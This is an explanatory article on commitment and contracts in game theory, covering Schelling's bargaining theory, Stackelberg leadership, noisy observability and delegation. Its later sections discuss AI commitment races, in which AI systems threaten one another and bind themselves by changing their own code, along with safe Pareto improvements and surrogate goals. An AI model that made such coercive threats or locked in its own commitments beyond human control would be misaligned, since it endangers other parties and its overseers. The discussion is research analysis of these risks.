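# Commitment and Contracts as Means to Cooperation, and the Theory of Precommitment

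## Why agents who need each other still defect, and what commitment is

In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a commitment is a step an agent takes now to remove one of its later options or make that option less attractive. A precommitment is a commitment the agent makes in advance, because it expects temptation or wants others to expect a certain act. A contract has a similar effect. The parties agree on acts or payments for stated circumstances, and a court or another enforcer holds them to the agreement. The agents may be people, firms, states or computer programs.

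The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. The game theorist Roger Myerson, in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), credits Schelling's work on commitment with a decisive influence on how game theory developed after 1960. Commitment matters for cooperation because agents who would all gain by helping one another often don't, since each does better still by defecting, which means taking the others' help and withholding its own.

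### An exchange that both want and neither makes

Ana has a motor that Ben's machine needs, and Ben has a pump that Ana's machine needs. Handing over a part costs its owner 2, and receiving the missing part is worth 5. Each chooses once, at the same time, whether to hand over their part, and nobody enforces anything. Ana's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Ben gives | Ben withholds |
|---|---|---|
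| Ana gives | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| Ana withholds | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If Ben gives, Ana gets 3 by giving and 5 by withholding. If Ben withholds, she gets −2 by giving and 0 by withholding. So withholding is better by 2 whatever Ben does (game theorists say that it dominates giving). The 2 is what she saves by not giving, since her choice doesn't affect whether the pump arrives. Ben is in the same position, so both withhold and both get 0.

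This outcome is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Moving to mutual giving would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, because both players would go from 0 to 3. But Myerson explains that people cannot all believe a prediction that is not an equilibrium, because believing it would make at least one of them want to act differently. If Ana and Ben both expect an exchange, each has a reason to keep the part.

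The exchange is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two prisoners each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a version in which two people would each rather have the other's cap, and remarks that any market for mutually beneficial exchange has to overcome the dilemma or avoid it. Only the order of the payoffs matters (5 > 3 > 0 > −2), and Ana needs to know only her own payoffs, not Ben's, to see that she does better by defecting. The broader term, social dilemma, covers situations with any number of parties in which each gains by defecting, though all are better off if all cooperate.

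Ana and Ben would both still withhold if Ana chose first and Ben saw her choice before making his own. We can solve such a game backward, starting from the last choice. If Ana has given, Ben gets 3 for giving and 5 for withholding, so he withholds. If she has withheld, he gets −2 for giving and 0 for withholding, so he again withholds. Ana can work this out, and she sees that giving would leave her at −2 and withholding at 0. She therefore keeps her motor, and nothing changes hands. In the eighteenth century, David Hume described the same impasse between two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, and both lose their harvests.

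Ben is worse off here because he is free to withhold the pump. If Ana had known that he could not keep it after receiving the motor, she would have given him the motor, and he would have ended with 3 instead of 0.

### When the task pays only if both contribute

Now suppose that Ana and Ben are building one machine together. It runs only if each contributes a part, and a running machine is worth 5 to each of them. Contributing a part still costs 2.

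| | Ben gives | Ben withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gives | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
| Ana withholds | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

The exchange and the shared machine are both mutually dependent tasks, because no party can reach its goal without something that another party controls. With the shared machine, Ana needs Ben as much as she did in the exchange. But if she expects him to give, she gets 3 by giving and 0 by withholding, so she has no wish to defect. She can no longer benefit from his contribution without making her own. Agents are therefore tempted to defect when they benefit from another's help whether or not they help in return, and not simply because they depend on each other.

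The shared machine still poses a problem because it has two Nash equilibria that involve no randomising. Both agents may give, but if each expects the other to withhold, both withhold, and neither can do better by changing course alone. Games like this are called stag hunts, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can take a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The problem is one of assurance. If Ana thinks Ben will give with probability p, giving is worth 5p − 2 to her, so she should give when p is above 40%. That threshold is fairly low; with the payoffs that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for its hunters, it is 75%.

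Cooperation gets harder as the number of parties grows. Imagine ten parties, each holding one necessary part, with the same cost and the same value to each. If Ana thinks each of the other nine has a 50% chance of contributing, and that they choose independently, the machine runs with probability 1 in 512 when she contributes. She would have to think each of them about 90% reliable for contributing to be worthwhile. Bad expectations can also sustain themselves. Myerson imagines two islands whose inhabitants play the same stag hunt every day, one population expecting friendliness and the other aggression. The second is poorer only because of what its people expect of one another, and an islander there who acts as though on the richer island only ends up worse off.

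With two parties, taking turns solves the shared-machine problem. Once Ana has put her motor in, Ben gets 3 by adding the pump and 0 by keeping it, so he adds it. Ana foresees this and puts her motor in. There is still a Nash equilibrium in which Ben plans to withhold whatever she does and Ana therefore withholds. Neither gains by changing alone, since Ben never has to act on his plan after a gift. But if she did give, sticking to the plan would leave him with 0 instead of 3. To rule out such cases, Reinhard Selten introduced the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies remain best responses from every point in the game onward, so the equilibrium can't depend on an empty threat or promise. When Ana moves first, the only such equilibrium has both giving in the shared machine and both withholding in the exchange. Myerson connects Selten's interest in the matter to a 1964 remark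 in which Selten noted that Schelling had raised the question of how people commit themselves, while cooperative game theory had assumed it away.

With real people, it can be hard to tell which of the two tables applies. Farrell and Rabin (1996) note in *Cheap Talk* that people who play a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes tend to behave as if they wanted to cooperate provided the other does. If Ana felt guilt worth 3 at keeping the motor after Ben handed over the pump, her payoff would fall from 5 to 2. If Ben felt the same way, they would face a stag hunt. The payoffs in both tables already include everything the agents care about.

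### Temptation, exposure and terms

Commitment may help with three separate but easily confused obstacles. One is temptation, the extra 2 that Ana or Ben gets by withholding in the exchange. It exists even when each is certain what the other will do.

Whoever moves first is exposed. Ana contributes her 2 before she knows what Ben will do, and economists call it hold-up when a partner exploits an investment that someone has already made. Ben's temptation to defect makes Ana's exposure dangerous, but doubt alone is enough. If she cannot tell whether Ben sees the task as a shared machine or as an exchange he can profit from, she should hold back unless she thinks there is at least a 40% chance that he sees it as a shared machine.

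Schelling's remedy is to divide the deal into small steps. If two parties have each agreed to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, they can alternate small contributions, so that neither ever risks more than one of them. Ana and Ben could likewise split their parts into ten deliveries costing 0.2 and worth 0.5 each, if motors and pumps could be divided that way. Backward reasoning undermines this plan. Whoever is due to make the last delivery has no reason to make it, so there is no reason to make the one before it, and so on back to the first. But people don't seem to reason like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that players in long repeated dilemmas of known length behave much like players in open-ended ones until the final few rounds. Schelling's advice may therefore work better for people than for agents who calculate perfectly.

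The dispute over terms would remain even if everyone were trustworthy. Mutual giving yields a surplus of 6, the total gain over what the two get with no agreement. If money can change hands, Ana may ask Ben for 2 on top of the pump, which would leave her with 5 and him with 1. He would still prefer that to no agreement, but he could ask the same of her. As Schelling observes, at any point within the range of terms that both prefer to no agreement, at least one party would have been willing to accept less, and the other knows it.

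The problem can be worse when only one party can do the job. In another of Schelling's examples, running a scout troop takes 10 hours a week, and each of two neighbours values the troop at 8 hours of their own time. Together they value it at 16 hours, more than it takes to run, but neither has a reason to run it unless the other can compensate them.

### Commitment as a change to the later game

A commitment changes the choice that an agent will face later. Some commitments remove an option. For example, Ben might give his pump to a carrier with irrevocable orders to release it as soon as the motor arrives. Others attach a penalty to an option. Schelling's house buyer, who values a house at $20,000, makes an enforceable bet that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he is not bluffing when he refuses to pay it.

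This idea is narrower than the everyday one. Fileva (2012), in *T. Shelling. Strategies of Commitment and Other Essays*, contrasts Schelling's usage with a moral tradition in which to commit oneself is to bind oneself with reasons. On her reading, Schelling treats commitment as behaviour that aims to influence what others expect, so a promise that nobody believed has failed even if its maker keeps it. She objects that a man who stays faithful to a woman who never believed his vow has surely, in some sense, succeeded in committing himself. Defining commitment by its effect on later options avoids this dispute, because an option can be removed or made less attractive without anyone else knowing. The definition also covers commitments that have no audience.

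An intention doesn't change the payoffs in the table. Ben may sincerely intend to hand over the pump after he gets the motor, and Ana may even be able to see that he does. But once he has the motor, he still gains 2 by keeping the pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why we should expect anyone to carry out an intention when they would benefit from ignoring it.

Predicting that Ben will give doesn't remove Ana's reason to withhold in the exchange either. Suppose they choose simultaneously and she thinks there is a 90% chance that he will give. Giving is then worth 2.5 to her and withholding 4.5, so withholding is still better by 2. (Philosophers dispute the special case in which Ben is a replica of Ana, so that her own choice is evidence about his.) With the shared machine, the same prediction is enough to make her give, because she lacked only confidence that he would.

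A warning reports incentives that the speaker already has. If Ben, moving second on the shared machine, tells Ana that he will keep his pump if she keeps her motor, he is describing what he would do anyway. In Schelling's account of threats, someone who says they will fight if attacked is only communicating their incentives, while someone who threatens an act they would have no reason to perform needs a way to bind themselves to it. Ben also needs a way to bind himself when he assures Ana, in the exchange, that he will give if she does, because when the time comes he will not want to.

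Cheap talk consists of messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for a statement about one's own plans. It is self-committing if the listener's belief in it gives the speaker a reason to carry it out, and self-signalling if the speaker wants it believed only when it is true. "I will give" fails both tests in the exchange. Ana would rather withhold even if Ben believes her, and she wants him to believe her whatever she plans. Ben also has no reason to give, even if he believes her.

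For the shared machine, the statement is self-committing, and Ana gains nothing by lying, because she gets 0 if she withholds, whatever Ben does. In some other stag hunts, a player can gain by lying. Farrell and Rabin discuss an example of Robert Aumann's in which a hunter who secretly goes after rabbits gets 8 if the partner hunts stag and 7 if the partner also hunts rabbits, and so benefits from falsely promising to hunt stag. Aumann concluded that talk would achieve nothing in this game. Farrell and Rabin suspect it would still help a good deal, and experiments give some support to the general point that talk matters. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, subjects played three simple games with no information about their opponents, with cheap talk, or after seeing the opponent's previous action. Talk and observation both raised cooperation and payoffs, though imperfectly, and which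 helped more depended on the game.

Unlike talk, a penalty changes the payoffs in the exchange. Suppose that before choosing, Ana and Ben both accept a fine of 3 for withholding.

| | Ben gives | Ben withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gives | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| Ana withholds | 2, −2 | −3, −3 |

Giving is now best whatever the other does. It yields 3 rather than 2 if the other gives, and −2 rather than −3 if the other withholds. Any fine above 2 has this effect, because withholding never gained more than 2; a fine of 1.5 would leave the dilemma intact. If the fine works, nobody pays it. But a fine only for withholding from a partner who gave would work like guilt, turning the exchange into a stag hunt in which mutual withholding remains an equilibrium.

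Who has to accept the fine depends on the order of moves. If Ana and Ben choose simultaneously, a fine on Ben alone would make him give while Ana withheld, leaving him at −2, so he would refuse it. Schelling therefore holds that both must be able to make enforceable promises if they move at once, but that one such promise is enough if the other party can go first. If Ana moves first, only Ben needs the fine, and he would want it because it raises his payoff from 0 to 3. The fine must apply only if Ana has given her motor. If it applied whenever Ben withheld, he would hand over the pump even after she had kept her motor, so she would keep it and collect 5.

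## Binding oneself to influence others

If Ben accepts a fine for keeping his pump, the fine also influences Ana, because she acts on what she expects him to do. Ben can gain by having fewer options because others respond to what he might do. If nobody else's choice depended on his, he could leave a bad option unused, and removing it would help only if he expected to be tempted by it.

Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled that he hit on this idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory (though not the book itself). He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice. His 1956 essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The essay is mostly about how bargainers divide gains rather than create them, so it's worth asking whether each kind of commitment he describes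 helps both parties or only the one who makes it.

### Unconditional commitments, promises and threats

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other on a narrow road, and each can dare (drive on) or swerve.

| | Ben dares | Ben swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Ana dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Ana swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If Ana throws her steering wheel out of the window and Ben sees it, he has to choose between crashing, which gives him −9, and swerving, which gives him 1, so he swerves and she gets 5. Schelling describes this tactic as leaving the other side the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision, a phrase he takes from accident law. Ana's commitment is unconditional, since she will drive on whatever Ben does. The two payoffs add up to 6 in every outcome except a crash, so Ben loses whatever Ana gains compared with both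 swerving.

An unconditional commitment to give doesn't help in the exchange of motor and pump. If Ana binds herself to hand over her motor no matter what, Ben still does better by keeping the pump, and she ends up with −2.

Ana needs Ben's action to depend on hers. If she sends the motor first and a fine binds Ben to hand over the pump once it arrives, the exchange goes through. Schelling calls this kind of commitment a promise. A threat is also a rule for responding, but it binds an agent to do something that harms both sides if the other doesn't comply, as when a union commits to a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Whether a rational agent could follow either kind of rule without being bound is a separate question.

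If Ben's promise works, he has to keep it and pay the 2 for the pump, whereas someone whose threat works never has to carry it out. Schelling infers that a threat can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe.

Some situations require both. Suppose Ana still moves first but has another deal available, so that withholding her motor from Ben leaves her with 4 instead of 0. Ben can wreck that deal, which would reduce his own payoff by 1 and leave her with 1.

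| What Ben binds himself to do | Ana's payoff if she gives | Ana's payoff if she withholds | Outcome (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | 4 | 4, 0 |
| Give if she gives | 3 | 4 | 4, 0 |
| Wreck her deal if she withholds | −2 | 1 | 1, −1 |
| Both | 3 | 1 | 3, 3 |

If Ben makes only the promise, Ana prefers her other deal. If he makes only the threat, she would get nothing for her motor, so she withholds it and Ben has to carry out the threat. Schelling analyses a game of this type, in which a player has to commit to answering each of the other player's choices with the opposite of what he would otherwise do. Ben's double commitment raises the total from 4 to 6, but Ana ends up with 3 instead of 4. The threat hurts her by making her alternative worse, whereas she could have ignored the promise alone and taken her 4.

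Promises and threats also differ in who should be able to cancel them. Ana can have the power to release Ben from a promise to her, because she wants him to keep it. She would release him from a threat against her, so a threat needs backing from someone or something she doesn't control. Schelling points out that the legal "right" to be sued helps corporations, because it lets them make promises that lenders and customers will believe. A kidnapper and his prisoner could both benefit from a similar way to make promises binding. The kidnapper may want to free the prisoner, and the prisoner may be willing to stay silent, but neither can find a way to guarantee that silence. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could commit an act in front of the kidnapper for which he could later be blackmailed.

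### What it takes to be bound

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Many commitment devices are weaker than they look. In his example, a house buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. The third party collects only if the buyer pays more, so the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. If all three can negotiate, the range of possible prices is the same as before the bet. Betting with many people would help the buyer, because it would cost the seller more to bring them all into the negotiation.

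Negotiators can also bind themselves by staking their reputations. Union leaders may persuade their members that management can pay $2 an hour, and that any negotiator who gets less is incompetent. They then can't accept $1.60 without risking their own positions. But this works only if the members will learn both the demand and the result, so the other side may try to keep the talks secret. Neither side knows exactly how strong such a commitment is. Schelling thinks that a bargainer can hold out more credibly for a principle, such as profit sharing, than for a bare figure like $2.07½, because the other side can ask why $2.02¼ wouldn't do.

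Vague terms are a particular problem for threats because, once a threat has failed to deter, both sides would like an excuse not to see it carried out, and any loophole provides one. Schelling advises tying threats to visible acts and, where possible, dividing them into small steps. A donor who threatens to end all aid if the recipient misuses funds may not be believed, but one who threatens to cut aid slightly after each misuse can show early on that it will follow through.

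The target of a threat can also bind itself first. If a police officer writes the licence number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before speaking to the driver, the officer can't withdraw the ticket, so the driver has no reason to make a threat. Being unreachable can work too, but only if the target becomes unreachable before the other side has committed to the threat.

Schelling offers these cases as illustrations, and he concedes that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using the tactic deliberately. The cases are weak evidence of how often the tactic succeeds. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) criticizes his bargaining theory on historical grounds, arguing that he misrepresents the confrontations over Cuba and Vietnam that he uses to support it.

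### The value of moving first

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied markets in which one firm chooses its output and a rival then responds. Game theorists now use the term "Stackelberg game" for any game in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and picks the best reply. Suppose Ana and Ben run competing firms, and each can build a large plant or a small one.

| | Ben builds small | Ben builds large |
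|---|---|---|
| Ana builds large | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Ana builds small | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Ana's payoff is 1 higher with a small plant than with a large one, whatever Ben does. Ben wants a small plant if hers is large and a large plant if hers is small. If they choose simultaneously, she builds small, he builds large, and each gets 4. But if she builds a large plant first and he sees it, he builds a small one, and she gets 5. Ana gains by committing to an action that she would never choose in the simultaneous game. Ben's payoff falls from 4 to 2, and the total falls from 8 to 7, so a commitment can benefit the person who makes it while reducing the total payoff.

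Ana can do better still by committing to a lottery. She could leave the decision to a device that builds the large plant with a probability just above 50%. Ben can inspect the device but has to choose before he sees the result. A small plant is still his best reply (at exactly 50%, he would average 2.5 with either size), and Ana gets about 5.5 on average.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, analysed commitments to such lotteries, which game theorists call mixed strategies. They proved that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as the same player's Nash equilibrium payoffs when both players choose simultaneously. They are also at least as high as her payoffs in correlated equilibria, in which players act on signals from a shared random device. The basic reason is that a leader can always commit to whatever she would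 have played anyway. Von Stengel and Zamir had to compare sets of payoffs because a follower who is indifferent between replies may choose one that is bad for the leader.

The guarantee depends on lotteries being available. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Whoever has to show a coin first loses, but a player who commits to a fair toss gives the opponent no advantage.

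Commitments that only narrow the options can backfire too. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, studied a leader who can commit to a set of actions without fixing which one she will take. If the available sets divide her actions into separate intervals, her payoff lies between those from simultaneous play and full commitment. With other collections of sets, she can get less than her worst payoff from simultaneous play.

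### When the other side can't see clearly

Suppose now that Ben misreads the size of Ana's plant 1% of the time. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise of this kind eliminates the first-mover advantage. If Ben is certain that Ana builds large, he will treat any report of a small plant as a mistake and build small regardless. Ana can then build small and get 6 instead of 5, so "Ana builds large, Ben builds small" can't be an equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomising is the outcome they would reach if both chose at the same time, in which each gets 4.

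This result is surprising because Ana's plant is still irreversible. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. In the plant example, Ana builds large 99% of the time. Ben builds small whenever he sees a large plant, and about 49% of the time when he sees a small one. A report of a small plant is as likely to be true as false, so Ben has reason to pay attention to it. Ana gets about 4.99, nearly the full value of commitment. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, notes that Bagwell himself had pointed out this kind of equilibrium.

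The same reasoning applies to Ben's promise in the exchange. If Ana were certain that he had bound himself, she would hand over the motor even after a report that he hadn't, so he could gain 2 by not binding himself. With a 1% chance that the report is wrong, however, there is an equilibrium in which he binds himself about 98.5% of the time. Ana always hands over the motor when he appears bound, and does so about 59% of the time when he doesn't. Ben's average payoff is 2.99, compared with 3 under perfect observation. There is also an equilibrium in which he never binds himself and she never hands over the motor, so the theory doesn't determine whether the exchange happens.

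In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) turned to games with more players. They found that, unless payoffs coincide in special ways, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise remains approximately an equilibrium outcome when the noise is small. But players may not reach that outcome. Schlag (2001) studied Bagwell's game under many evolutionary and learning processes, and under almost all of them play can end up at the equilibrium with no first-mover advantage.

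The laboratory evidence is more favourable to commitment. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment in which people played four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, varying in how accurately the second mover learned what the first had done. It found no support for his prediction among experienced players. A small chance of misreading a commitment therefore seems a smaller obstacle for people than the pure-strategy theory suggests, though one simple game is limited evidence.

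### Committing through a delegate

An agent can also commit by handing the decision to someone with different instructions or incentives. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in future cases. Similarly, a firm's owners can reward managers for sales as well as profits, so that rivals expect the managers to compete harder than the owners would.

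Delegation can also support cooperation if everyone can see the delegates' contracts. Suppose that Ana and Ben must choose simultaneously in the exchange. Each hires a delegate under a public contract that pays a fixed fee if the employer ends up with at least 3. If both delegates give, both earn the fee, and neither can earn more by withholding. Ben might instead hire a delegate whose pay rises with every unit Ben gets, and who would therefore keep the pump. But Ana's delegate would see from that contract that no fee was available either way, and could withhold the motor without losing anything. Ben would get 0, so he does better with the first contract. This relies on delegates doing what their employers hope when their own pay is the same either way. More generally, Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai proved in *Observable Contracts* (1991) that delegates with public contracts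 can reach any efficient outcome that both employers prefer to an equilibrium of the original game.

Secret contracts are much less useful. Ben could show Ana a contract that rewards his delegate for handing over the pump, then privately pay the delegate more to keep it. Ana would expect this and withhold her motor. Michael Katz found in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that unobservable contracts often lead to the same outcome as having no delegates. The exceptions arise when the hiring relationship itself changes how delegates behave in ways outsiders can predict, for instance because the delegates dislike risk.

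### When both sides bind themselves

Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If everyone knows what the others would accept, bargaining becomes a contest to be first with a final offer. But if people bargain by letter, and signing an offer binds its writer, the buyer may commit to paying no more than $16,000 after the seller has already mailed a commitment to accept no less than $19,000. They then cannot make a sale, although both would have preferred many of the prices in between to no sale.

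Bargainers can have an incentive to attempt commitment even when they understand this risk. Suppose Ana and Ben are bargaining over the surplus of 6 from their exchange. Each can try to commit to taking virtually all of it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the other. If only one attempt succeeds, that party gets 6 and the other gets 0. If neither succeeds, they split the surplus equally, and if both succeed, there is no deal.

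If Ben doesn't try to commit himself, Ana gets 3 by refraining and 3 + 3*q* by trying. If Ben does try, she gets 3(1 − *q*) by refraining and 3(1 − *q*)(1 + *q*) by trying. As long as *q* is strictly between 0 and 1 and trying takes little enough effort, she should try whatever Ben does, and so should he. But both then do worse than if neither had tried, so they are in a social dilemma again, this time one where they defect by trying to commit. With *q* at 50%, each expects 2.25 instead of 3, and talks break down a quarter of the time. With *q* at 90%, each expects 0.57, and talks break down 81% of the time.

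The example simplifies a model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008). They found that when commitment attempts have a small cost and sometimes fail, only one outcome survives the repeated removal of dominated strategies, and in it conflict occurs with probability *q*². If attempts never fail, three outcomes survive. In two of them, one side gets everything, and in the third, conflict is highly likely. They built on Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), in which bargainers try to commit before they know how costly backing down will be. Crawford showed that rational bargainers can then reach an impasse even though an agreement would benefit both.

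After a breakdown, both parties would like to undo their commitments, but as Schelling notes, they disagree about how, because whoever backs down first gets the worse deal. He also thinks the fear that both sides will commit at once may deter people from committing at all, but in the model that fear isn't strong enough to stop them.

### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that competing to commit first pushes agents to think less before they commit. He considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their incentives came about. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. But the sooner it commits, the less it knows about the world, the other agents and the commitment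 itself. The agents would do better as a group if they waited and learned more, but each gains by moving early.

He counts an agent as moving "first" if it commits before it learns of, or works out, the other's commitment, whether or not it commits earlier in time. Two agents can therefore both move first, as when both drivers in a game of Chicken throw out their steering wheels.

Even agents that want only to resist bullying could end up in conflict. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, two advanced AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 10 units, of which Ben can use at most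 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ana 6.67 and Ben 3.33. If each is committed to the standard that favours them, their demands add up to 11.67, and each sees the other as demanding more than a fair share.

An obvious objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to influence others leads agents to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that devastating threats are fairly rare among humans. He answers that software can bind itself more easily and credibly than a person can, by changing its code, and that concern for reputation may restrain it less. These are plausible reasons to worry, but they don't show that races are likely, and Kokotajlo says he isn't certain the problem is big.

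In April 2025, the reply *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) proposed a solution based partly on the idea that an agent can easily resist being influenced if it makes its own commitment before simulating the other agent. Within days, the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and fell back on a narrower claim that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposal may still keep the overlap from escalating into disaster.

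The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, warns that greater transparency could make aggressive commitments more credible and so more tempting, though it would also let agents check cooperative ones. Its paper *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* covers agents that can verify each other's decision procedures, for example by reading source code. If verification is delayed, the problem of the crossed letters returns. The Center's April 2026 research agenda gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same.

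### Safe Pareto improvements

Ana and Ben could avoid a crash in Chicken by agreeing in advance to toss a coin for who swerves. Each would get 3 on average. But if Ana expects Ben to swerve without the agreement, she expects to get 5 and will refuse it. Ben will also refuse if he expects Ana to swerve. Each also has a reason to claim to be confident that the other will swerve, even if they aren't.

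*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes a way around this disagreement. A safe Pareto improvement changes the game so that every party does at least as well as it would have done in the original, however the original would have gone. In the paper's example, two countries claim the same desert, and each delegates the decision to a commission it trusts. Each commission can use the military to demand the desert or only to defend the country's existing territory, and if both demand the desert, the countries go to war.

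| | Second country demands | Second country refrains |
|---|---|---|
| First country demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| First country refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country could also choose not to raise an army, but an armed neighbour would then invade it, so neither commission would normally consider this. The countries improve on the default by instructing both commissions to leave the armies at home and send only a political leader if they want to demand the desert. They also make a clash of leaders as bad for the commissions as a war, for example by docking their pay by the same amount. The commissions then face the same payoff table as before, so they have the same reasons to press or yield. But if both demand the desert, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3.

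If each commission demands with probability 25%, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the chance of a clash is 1 in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries can see that the new instructions are better without knowing how likely a clash is, because the instructions make a clash better for both and no outcome worse.

The argument relies on two assumptions about the commissions. First, they never use dominated strategies, and removing those strategies doesn't affect their play. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way, even if the actions have different names. The instructions must also be visible and binding, and each must apply only if the other country gives a matching one. Otherwise a country could send its army against a neighbour that had left its own at home. The two assumptions are mild for idealised delegates,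 but less so for people. A commission might fear a pretend war less than a real one, and then it may press its demands harder.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) extends the idea by deriving the improvements from commitments that others can verify after the fact, which may be easier to arrange than access to a delegate's instructions. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends it to someone who chooses which game other people will play and wants to know whether one game is certain to turn out better than another, without predicting how they will play either.

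*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds commitments to pay money. In one example, Ana and Ben play the version of Chicken in the table above with written tokens. They bind themselves to swerve in reality whatever the tokens show, which gives each of them 3. They also commit to payments that reproduce the original payoffs. If one token shows "dare" and the other "swerve", the player whose token shows "swerve" pays the other 2, leaving the payer with 1 and the other player with 5. If both show "dare", each pays 12 to an outsider and is left with 3 − 12 = −9.

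Before playing, Ana and Ben sell the outsider the right to those payments. A buyer who expects each player to dare with probability 1/6, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, should be willing to pay 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67. Ana and Ben split the money, which raises each player's expected payoff from 2.67 to 3. Each still loses as much in a clash as before, so their incentives to dare or swerve are the same, but the wealth they lose now goes to the buyer instead of being destroyed.

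The sale must not affect how the players act. The buyer must not be able to influence them, and they shouldn't learn the price until after they have played, since the price would reveal how likely the buyer thinks a clash is. They also must not commit to daring before the sale, because that would raise the price. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, under these conditions, an improvement exists in nearly every game whose total payoff can vary.

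To test their other methods, they generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments between the players produced improvements substantially more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because money lets each side propose versions that favour itself. Random payoffs only roughly represent real disputes, so the results are better for comparing methods than for estimating how often the methods would work in practice.

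Choosing among improvements is thus itself a bargaining problem, and Ana and Ben could make incompatible commitments there too. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this among three reasons why agents might turn down a safe Pareto improvement. The other two are that, if a clash becomes less harmful, a counterpart that joins the scheme may demand more than it otherwise would, and one that stays out may bargain harder against an agent known to participate. An agent might address the first of these two worries by joining only if the counterpart demands no more than it would have if the agent had refused.

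*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives conditions under which every agent would individually choose to take part in "renegotiation." Each agent submits a program that carries out its original strategy but switches to an outcome better for everyone if the strategies clash. According to the center, this leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. But the proof assumes that agents commit independently, that they don't expect to be punished by counterparts who stay out, and that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments, a far stronger requirement than seeing what the other side actually did.

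The center is also working on surrogate goals. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld developed the idea there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 post. The designer of an AI gives it a second goal that it cares about slightly more than its original one, so that anyone threatening the AI will target the second goal. If someone then carries out the threat, it doesn't harm anything the designer originally valued.

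The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help, but it worries that people or early AIs could rule them out by accident. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then leave no humans to approve a surrogate goal. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a way to test current models for such commitments, but the center reported in its *Summer Update 2026* that a shortage of researchers was holding the work back. The center also hasn't settled when agents would need to adopt safe Pareto improvements. Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitment, because an agent that sets its demands after a surrogate goal has deflected the damage has less reason to keep them modest.

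## Binding one's own future choices

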